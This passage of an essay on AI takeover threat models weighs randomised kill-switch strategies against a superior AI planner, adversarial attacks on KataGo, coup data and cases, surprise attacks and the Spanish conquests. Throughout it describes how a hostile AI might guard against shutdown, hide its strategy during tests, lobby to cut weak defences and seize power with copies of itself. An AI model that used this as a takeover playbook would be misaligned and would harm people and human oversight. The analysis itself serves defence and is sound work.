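If people always choose A, an AI that foresees this will guard A, and they will never succeed. If they choose A with probability *a*, they succeed with probability 0.2(1 − *a*) when the AI guards A, and with probability 0.6*a* when it guards B. Raising *a* lowers the first probability and raises the second, so they do best when the two are equal, at *a* = 0.25. Their chance of success is then 15%, however well the AI understands them. The AI's best policy is to guard A three quarters of the time, which limits them to the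 same 15%.

People therefore use their weaker response three times out of four. This is worth doing only against a very good forecaster. If they simply chose A and the AI guessed this with probability *x*, they would succeed with probability 0.6(1 − *x*), which is more than 15% unless *x* is at least 75%.

The guarantee depends more on the weaker response than on the stronger one, as the table shows.

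| Success of A if unguarded | Success of B if unguarded | How often to choose A | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| 100% | 20% | 17% | 17% |
| 60% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 30% |

Making A infallible raises the guarantee by less than two percentage points, because the AI will usually guard A, while making B as good as A doubles the guarantee. People preparing for a conflict with a superior planner should therefore be wary of putting all their effort into one excellent kill switch.

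Two other changes would each raise the guarantee to 20%. If people could try both responses at once, the AI would guard A and leave B open. If the AI were unaware of B, it would always guard A, and people could always use B. In this example, a weak response that the AI has never thought of helps people more than the best possible randomising between two responses that it knows.

But if the AI can guard both responses, the guarantee is zero whatever probabilities people choose. Adding more responses does not solve the problem if the AI adds guards at the same rate. With ten responses that each work 20% of the time when unguarded, people have a 10% guarantee against an AI with five guards and 2% against an AI with nine. Choosing at random removes the AI's advantage from predicting people's choice, but none of the advantages it gets from resources. An AI with its own power supply and copies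 that people cannot reach may have guarded A, B and much else without predicting what people will do.

The theorem also assumes that the AI has to place its guards before it learns the result of the draw. If it can read the order to use B and move its guard in time, people are back to never succeeding, so rolling a die on a desk would be better than drawing a random number from a computer the AI can monitor.

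### Institutions that roll dice

Some institutions do randomise. In 2007 Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to place its vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols at random, with more weight on the places that most needed protection. The method assumes that attackers will watch the airport and learn the probabilities, so only the next day's schedule has to stay secret.

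Airport patrols are routine, and nobody has to defend sending one to a particular car park on a given day. It would be much harder to choose an emergency response to a hostile AI at random. In the example, the official in charge would have to use a response with a 20% chance of working because of a die roll, even though one with a 60% chance was available. If it failed, she would have to explain this to a parliament or a court. Many officials would be tempted to ignore the die.

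If officials gave in to that temptation and overruled the draw half the times it picked B, they would use A 62.5% of the time. An AI that noticed would always guard A, which would cut the officials' chance of success from 15% to 7.5%. People are also bad at being unpredictable without a randomizing device. When asked to make up random sequences in psychology experiments, they switch between options too often, and a good forecaster can exploit such habits.

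Confusion might accidentally give people some of the same protection. Nobody could have deduced from the London Metal Exchange's rulebook that its Hong Kong staff would switch off the price bands. But accidental responses do not occur with the right probabilities. A muddled government might act at very unpredictable times but always choose the same response.

A workable arrangement would probably have to take the decision away from the people who would be blamed for it. A legislature could publicly approve several responses and their probabilities in advance, and let a sealed draw pick one when the time came. Officials would have to maintain all the responses, including weak ones that seemed a waste of money in ordinary times. An AI with influence over budgets could recommend cutting the weak ones, and its advice might sound sensible.

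### A superhuman program that loses to bad play

Go has a fixed set of legal moves, so a Go program can list them all, but it can still misjudge what a move will do. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Programs like KataGo normally learn by playing against themselves. The attacking programs instead played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could also use KataGo's neural network to predict its reply in any position.

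Their first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that forbade early passing, and the attack lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So they trained another attacker, which used the *cyclic* attack: it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 steps of search before each move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps a move, which take more than an hour even on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

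The attacking programs are poor Go players that lose to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied their games and learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help. Playing online, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of his games. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several more of the best programs.

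This is the best evidence that a planner far stronger than any human can have a weakness that humans can exploit. But finding the weakness took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and unlimited practice against an opponent that stayed the same. Pelrine did not discover it by playing, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the professionals and enthusiasts who had used KataGo since 2019 had exploited it.

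### Defending against a whole class of attacks

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original attack soon stopped working against the newer networks. Wang and colleagues then trained the attack further, and it won 47% of games against a network from May 2023.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on later networks, along with two other defences. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old type was causing the vulnerability. The table shows how often new cyclic attacks succeeded against each defence.

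| Program under attack | Steps of search per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo with cyclic training positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with more such positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All the defences made attacks harder, but none withstood an attacker trained specifically against it. Another attack, unrelated to rings, beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games, at a lower level of search, by inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. By the time of the May 2024 network, the developers had worked on a known weakness for well over a year without removing it.

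These results suggest that a planner may not learn to guard against a whole class of responses by studying examples. Human beginners can easily defend against every variant of the cyclic attack once somebody explains it to them, because they understand what a ring is. KataGo learned to stop each variant it had seen, but an attack using a ring of a different size, or with a different group of stones inside it, could defeat it again. A future AI might form general concepts better than a 2024 Go program, and could then protect itself as the beginners do. But being superhuman at the game on average was not enough to give KataGo that ability.

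*Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes a similar cycle in defences against attacks on neural networks generally. Each defence counters a particular attack, and an attacker needs only one undefended route. This supports the doubters' case when people are attacking the AI, but weakens it when the AI is attacking a bank, an electricity grid or a government, because the AI then also needs only one route.

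### Which weaknesses people can reach

Stockfish also misjudges things that a human sees at once, as it did in the locked position with useless extra pieces. Yet nobody beats it regularly from an equal start. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes the only time its author remembers out-calculating the engine. He and a friend spent hours on a chess puzzle and concluded that the defender could hold a draw behind a blockade. Stockfish disagreed until they played through its suggested moves. Leela Chess Zero, which relies more on a neural network, does no better on such positions.

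When Stockfish overrates a blocked position, it shuffles its pieces for 50 moves and draws. A human who steered a losing game into such a position could save half a point, but would first have to survive long enough to build the blockade, and Stockfish exploits almost every mistake. The ring is worse for KataGo, which loses the game outright. The attacker can start building towards it from an empty board, and KataGo makes this easier because it evaluates its own position as winning. In his odds games, titotal lost every time he had only an extra knight. Stockfish presumably had its blind spot throughout, but he could not reach a position that exposed it.

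People facing a hostile AI might have one of the main advantages that KataGo's attackers had. The company that built the AI would hold copies, and could run them through millions of simulated conflicts to look for a weakness. But current language models often identify a situation as a possible test, whereas KataGo could not recognise a practice game and play differently. A hostile AI could hide its real strategy during the simulations, which would then not prepare people for it.

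The AI might also learn during the conflict. KataGo stayed the same while its attackers improved, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that updated itself as attackers probed it might be safer. They also found that defending against a known attack took relatively little computing power. In their nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. A weakness in a hostile AI might therefore work only once, and people would do best to save it for a response that could end the conflict.

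Ordinary development removes some weaknesses before any conflict starts. Developers fix costly mistakes that a model makes at work because they lose customers over them, and those fixes would also make a hostile model harder to beat. But developers mostly fix the mistakes that come up. One commenter on the Stockfish post explained that the engine's developers accept a change only if it passes a test in games of Stockfish against itself. Blocked positions are so rare in those games that code to detect them has not been worth the added complexity. Similarly, an AI built to write software and answer questions would rarely face a struggle with humans over switching it off during training. Its developers would have had little reason to correct its misjudgements about such a struggle, and a hostile AI would have had few safe chances to discover them itself.

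## What coups and surprise attacks show

Coup plotters also have few safe chances to find out what they have misjudged. They have to recruit helpers, hide what they are doing and choose a moment to act, and they cannot rehearse against the government they hope to overthrow. Coups involve the concealment, preparation and timing attributed to an AI in the counter-reply, and political scientists have records of several hundred coups.

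### Half of all attempts

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting leader. The attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Of the 457 attempts in the dataset, 227 (49.7%) succeeded.

Later versions of Powell and Thyne's data give much the same success rate. *Coups and Regimes* reports 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports 111 successes and 112 failures in Africa alone. The totals may still change, because Powell and Thyne announced substantial revisions in August 2026, when they added a new attempt in Niger.

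Their data leave out plots that never reached an open attempt, which are hard to verify and which governments sometimes invent. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* includes such plots, listing 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Plotters succeeded in 54% of attempts, or 41% of all cases if the conspiracies count as failures.

Capozza (2026) argues in *When Coups Win* that a success rate near one half may reflect plotters' appetite for risk more than their skill. Suppose a plotter would gain *b* from success and lose *k* from failure. Acting is worthwhile once the chance of success exceeds *k*/(*b* + *k*), which is one half when *b* and *k* are equal. Plotters with equal stakes who judge their chances accurately and act as soon as they reach that threshold will succeed half the time, however strong their governments are. Capozza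 thinks this is why the success rate has barely changed while attempts have become much rarer. An AI that expected its owners to replace it soon would accept worse odds than a human plotter would, so it might fail more often even if it planned better.

### A handbook for pre-emption

Much of the advice in the strategist Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968) is about blocking responses before anyone can make them. In a later article, *Why Turkey's Coup d'État Failed* (2016), Luttwak writes that the first rule is to seize the head of the government before doing anything else. The second is to make sure that mobile forces outside the plot cannot move or are too far away to intervene.

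Statistics support the first rule. In 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, plotters who captured the leader had an estimated 84% chance of success, compared with 25% for those who did not. These estimates adjust for differences such as the lead plotter's rank, but part of the gap may still reflect the strength of the plot, since stronger plots are more likely to capture the leader. A presidential guard roughly halved the chance of capture, from 56% to 28%.

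In the preface to the revised edition of *Coup d'État*, Luttwak (2016) reports that security officials from more than one country told him they had used the handbook to design defences against coups. The most important defence is to keep several armed forces and spy services separate, so that none has a monopoly of force and each can inform on the others. South Korea gave up this protection in 1977, when it merged three security organisations to coordinate better against North Korea. Two years later Chun Doo-hwan, the general in charge of the merged organisation, used it to seize power.

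Luttwak also describes a failed plot in 1972, when fighter jets attacked the airliner carrying King Hassan II of Morocco, reportedly on the orders of his defence minister, Mohammad Oufkir. Searchers later found a heavily annotated copy of Luttwak's handbook on Oufkir's desk. The plan targeted the ruler directly, as the handbook recommends, but the pilots shot badly and the king landed safely.

### Making victory look certain

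The political scientist Naunihal Singh thinks coups depend less on force than Luttwak's rules suggest. According to a War on the Rocks review of his book *Seizing Power* (2014), he treats a coup as a game of uncertainty in which people tend to choose the side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to convince senior officers that most of the army has already joined them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook.

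*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses a mathematical model of this problem. Each potential participant decides privately whether to join a coup, which succeeds if the share who join is at least θ, the strength of the regime. A participant gains *b* by joining a successful coup and loses *k* by joining a failed one. Nobody knows θ exactly, but each person has a private impression of it and joins if the regime looks weak enough.

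Consider somebody who is exactly undecided. For that person, the chance of success must be *k*/(*b* + *k*), as in the calculation for a single plotter. If everyone's impressions are very accurate, the undecided person cannot tell whether most others are slightly more optimistic or slightly more pessimistic, so any turnout from nobody to everybody seems equally likely. The chance that turnout reaches θ is then 1 − θ. Setting the two equal shows that the coup succeeds only if

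θ < *b*/(*b* + *k*)

Suppose a coup needs 40% of the officers to join. If each officer would gain as much from success as they would lose from failure, a coup can need up to 50% of the officers and still succeed, so this one does. If each would lose three times as much from failure as they would gain from success, that limit falls to 25% and the coup fails, although the same officers could still win by joining together.

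Even a leader with much better foresight than everyone else would have to predict what officers expect other officers to do, and a broadcast or rumour can change those expectations within an hour.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced that they were taking over the country. They included the vice-president, the prime minister, the head of the KGB and the ministers of defence and the interior. They wanted to stop a treaty, due to be signed the next day, that would have given much of the central government's power to the republics. The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had refused to cooperate, and they had cut off the telephones at his holiday home in Crimea.

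But the plotters left Boris Yeltsin free. He was the elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic, and was staying at a country house outside Moscow. KGB commandos were nearby that morning, but nobody ordered them to arrest him. Yeltsin drove to the Russian parliament building, climbed on a tank outside and denounced the takeover. State television, which the plotters controlled, showed the scene on the evening news. It also showed the vice-president's hands trembling at a press conference.

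In Singh's terms, the plotters had failed to make a fact. Any officer with a television could see that a prominent leader was resisting and that nobody had stopped him. Thousands of people gathered to protect the parliament building. On the second night, the plotters prepared to storm it, but officers in the units they relied on, including the KGB's commandos, refused to take part. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day. The plotters had held Gorbachev for three days, so the coup counts as a failure under Powell and Thyne's seven-day test.

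The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup failed to neutralise Boris Yeltsin, an obvious opponent. They seem to have hoped that he would bargain with them, since he and Gorbachev were rivals. A better forecaster would have expected him to resist and arrested him before dawn.

It is less clear that this would have saved the plot. Arresting a popular elected leader might also have brought out crowds, and the plotters would still have depended on soldiers who did not want to kill civilians. Foreseeing the refusals could have led them to look for more obedient troops or give up, but it could not have made the commandos willing to shoot.

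### Turkey, July 2016

The Turkish coup plotters reportedly planned to begin at three in the morning on 16 July 2016, when the streets would be quiet. On the afternoon of 15 July, an army officer told the intelligence service about part of the plot, and the military headquarters restricted flights and troop movements. The plotters started that evening instead, about six hours early. Waiting now carried a greater risk of discovery and arrest, so they accepted worse odds of success.

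According to MERIP's *Turkey in a Tailspin* (2016), President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his cabinet learned of the coup only once it was under way, and could not reach the heads of the armed forces or the intelligence service. The leaked warning may therefore have hurt the plotters mainly by making them hurry.

Soldiers blocked bridges in Istanbul while people were still out for the evening. Others forced the state broadcaster to announce that the military had taken power. But a team sent to seize Erdoğan at a seaside hotel arrived after he had left. Shortly after midnight he appeared by video call on a private television channel and asked people to go out into the streets. Large crowds did so. Much of the army and the police stayed loyal, and by morning the coup was collapsing. The violence had killed about 250 people, not counting the plotters.

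MERIP attributes the Turkish government's survival of the 2016 coup attempt to "gross incompetence" among the plotters. DW's *Coup failure* warns against judging the plan by its result, since the coup might have gone differently if the team sent after Erdoğan had arrived a few minutes earlier. It adds that the plotters would have struggled to hold the country even if they had won that night.

Better foresight would have helped with some of the steps that failed. The plotters could have expected Erdoğan to use his phone. Luttwak had already warned, in a preface covering events up to 2015, that seizing "the radio station" no longer gains plotters much in an age of social media. The plotters might have prevented the call by shutting down the mobile networks, but some of them were coordinating through a WhatsApp group, so this would also have disrupted their own side.

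The leak was harder to prevent. If 200 people know about a plot and each has a 1% chance of informing on it, the chance that nobody informs is only 13%. The plotters could know these odds and still not know whom to leave out.

The plotters also lacked power. Luttwak points out that they failed to immobilise loyal tanks, helicopters and jets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Where the Turkish Military Fails, Egypt’s Succeeds* contrasts the plotters with the Egyptian officers who removed their president in 2013. The Egyptian high command acted largely together, so it had much less need to predict which units would resist. Hale, in *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup*, asks whether any classic coup could now succeed in Turkey. If none could, better forecasting would only have given the plotters a reason not to try.

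### Surprise and victory

States that plan surprise attacks usually achieve surprise. The historian Barton Whaley studied battles from the First World War to the 1960s in *Stratagem* (1969) and found that attackers who used deception surprised their opponents in the large majority of cases. Attackers who achieved surprise suffered far fewer casualties relative to the enemy. The political scientist Richard Betts found in *Surprise Attack* (1982) that the victims had usually received warnings. Their leaders doubted the warnings, or hesitated because mobilising would be expensive and might provoke the other side.

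But an attacker can win the first days and lose the war, as several well-known cases illustrate.

| Attack | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany on France, 1940 | Broke through the Ardennes | France signed an armistice after six weeks |
| Germany on the Soviet Union, 1941 | Reached the outskirts of Moscow | Germany lost |
| Japan on the United States, 1941 | Sank or damaged eight battleships | Japan lost |
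| North Korea on South Korea, 1950 | Took Seoul in three days | Armistice close to the original border |
| Israel on Egypt, 1967 | Destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a morning | Israel won in six days |
| Egypt and Syria on Israel, 1973 | Crossed the Suez Canal and took much of the Golan Heights | Israel was ahead at the ceasefire, but Egypt later recovered Sinai by treaty |
| Argentina on Britain, 1982 | Took the Falkland Islands in a day | Britain retook them within eleven weeks |
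| Iraq on Kuwait, 1990 | Occupied the country in two days | A coalition drove Iraq out after seven months |

All eight attackers gained something at first, but only those of 1940 and 1967 clearly won. These are famous wars rather than a random sample, so the proportion is only a rough guide. In both victories, the first blows destroyed or cut off the forces that could have reversed the result. Most of the losing attackers left their opponents with industry, allies or territory beyond the attackers' reach.

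Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, correctly predicted the general course of the war. He had warned his prime minister that the navy could do well for six months or a year but that he had no confidence in what would follow. Japan still had no way to stop the United States from outbuilding it in ships and aircraft, so poor foresight was not the main reason it failed.

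Egypt prepared more thoroughly in 1973. President Anwar Sadat wanted to regain a foothold in the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967, and his planners prepared for each of Israel's likely responses. They had missile batteries to keep off the Israeli air force, infantry with portable missiles to stop its tanks, and water pumps to cut through the sand wall Israel had built along the Suez Canal. They disguised the build-up as a military exercise. Israel had made costly preparations after a similar alarm that spring, and no attack had come. Its military intelligence also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had better long-range weapons.

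The secret held until the early hours of 6 October, when a highly placed Egyptian source told the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service that an attack would come that day. Prime Minister Golda Meir ordered a large mobilisation in the morning but refused to strike first, partly because she feared losing American support. The source had said the attack would start around sunset, but it began at two in the afternoon, before most of the reserves could reach the front. For the first days of the war, Israel's response came too late, much as premise 4 requires.

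The Egyptians crossed the canal with far fewer losses than they had feared. Then Syria, which was losing on its own front, pressed Egypt to relieve it. On 14 October Egypt advanced beyond the protection of most of its missiles and lost more than 200 tanks. Israeli forces soon crossed the canal in the other direction and had cut off an entire Egyptian army by the time the fighting stopped.

Egypt had prepared well for what Israel would do, but it departed from its plan when its ally Syria got into difficulty. Sadat could survive the mistake because his aims were limited. He had shown that Israel could not hold the canal without significant losses, and diplomacy later returned the Sinai to Egypt. An AI that wanted permanent control could not settle for a strong opening followed by negotiations.

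### Cortés and Pizarro

Surprise mattered more when the two sides knew very little about each other. In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquests to answer the claim that anyone who takes over the world must first be more powerful than everyone else combined. He argues that small groups with better technology and strategy have beaten much larger societies.

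His most extreme case is Francisco Pizarro, who arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca ruler, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war and had an army of tens of thousands nearby. Pizarro invited him to meet in the town of Cajamarca, and Atahualpa came with several thousand attendants, most unarmed or lightly armed. Spanish soldiers hidden in the buildings around the square attacked with guns, horses and steel swords. They killed large numbers of people and captured Atahualpa without losing a Spaniard. He paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, and the Spanish executed him the following year.

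Capturing the leader worked as Luttwak's first rule would predict, because the Inca army did not attack while the Spanish held its ruler. Pizarro could follow the example of Hernán Cortés, who had seized the Aztec emperor Moctezuma in 1519. Atahualpa probably knew nothing about that, and he seems not to have realized that so small a group might try to capture him in front of his own army. People facing an AI would have more warning, because researchers have discussed treacherous AIs for decades, but a hostile AI could still do something that none of them had described.

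The conquerors were much worse at foreseeing what happened next. In 1520 Cortés had to leave the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, to fight a rival Spanish force that had come to arrest him. While he was away, his deputy massacred people at a religious festival and the city rose in revolt. The Spanish lost hundreds of men as they fled by night. In Peru, Pizarro installed Manco Inca as a puppet ruler, but Manco escaped in 1536 and besieged the Spanish in Cusco for months with a huge army. Supporters of a rival conquistador murdered Pizarro in 1541.

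The conquests continued despite these mistakes because the Spanish had advantages that did not depend on good forecasts. After the flight from Tenochtitlan, the city of Tlaxcala sheltered Cortés. Ships brought more men and horses, and smallpox killed many of his enemies, including Cuitláhuac, Moctezuma's successor as emperor.

Cortés made the final assault of 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, by Kokotajlo's figures. The Spanish later broke their treaties with those allies and ruled them too.

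Critics of the comparison credit disease more than strategy. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help his third example, Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal at about the same time. But Afonso took trading ports rather than whole empires. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that reading more history has not changed his overall opinion.

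The famous conquests are also a biased sample. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched inland with about 300 men. Only four are known to have survived. European technology and strategy would look less decisive if we considered every expedition instead of only the two most successful.

### From human plotters to an AI

Gaps in the records of coups could mislead in either direction. A careful plotter who foresees defeat and gives up leaves no record, so the data omit some of the cases where foresight worked best. They also omit plots that collapsed before anyone discovered them, which makes plotting look more successful than it is.

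An AI could avoid some of the problems that defeated the human plotters by using copies of itself instead of recruits. If the copies shared its aims, none would inform on the others, as the Turkish officer did, or refuse an order, as the Soviet commandos did. Replacing the 200 people in the example with such copies would remove 200 chances of betrayal, but identical copies would be more likely to all fail from the same cause.

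An AI planner could also act faster. Yeltsin had a morning to reach the parliament building, and Erdoğan had several hours to reach a television audience. An AI that could do everything through computers might have finished before either man knew anything was wrong. Where it needed soldiers, officials or engineers to cooperate, its speed would help much less, because it would have to wait for them to decide.

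After winning, an AI would face a harder task than most juntas. A junta takes over a working state, and most employees turn up the next day because the new government needs much the same things from them as the old one did. An AI that still depended on human maintainers would need them to keep working for a ruler that many of them might regard as a threat to their lives. Each maintainer would have to guess whether enough others would join a strike or sabotage, the same problem officers face in a coup. The AI could try to make resistance look hopeless, but it would have to do so for far longer than seven days. Manco Inca, for example, cooperated with the Spanish for more than two years before he besieged them.
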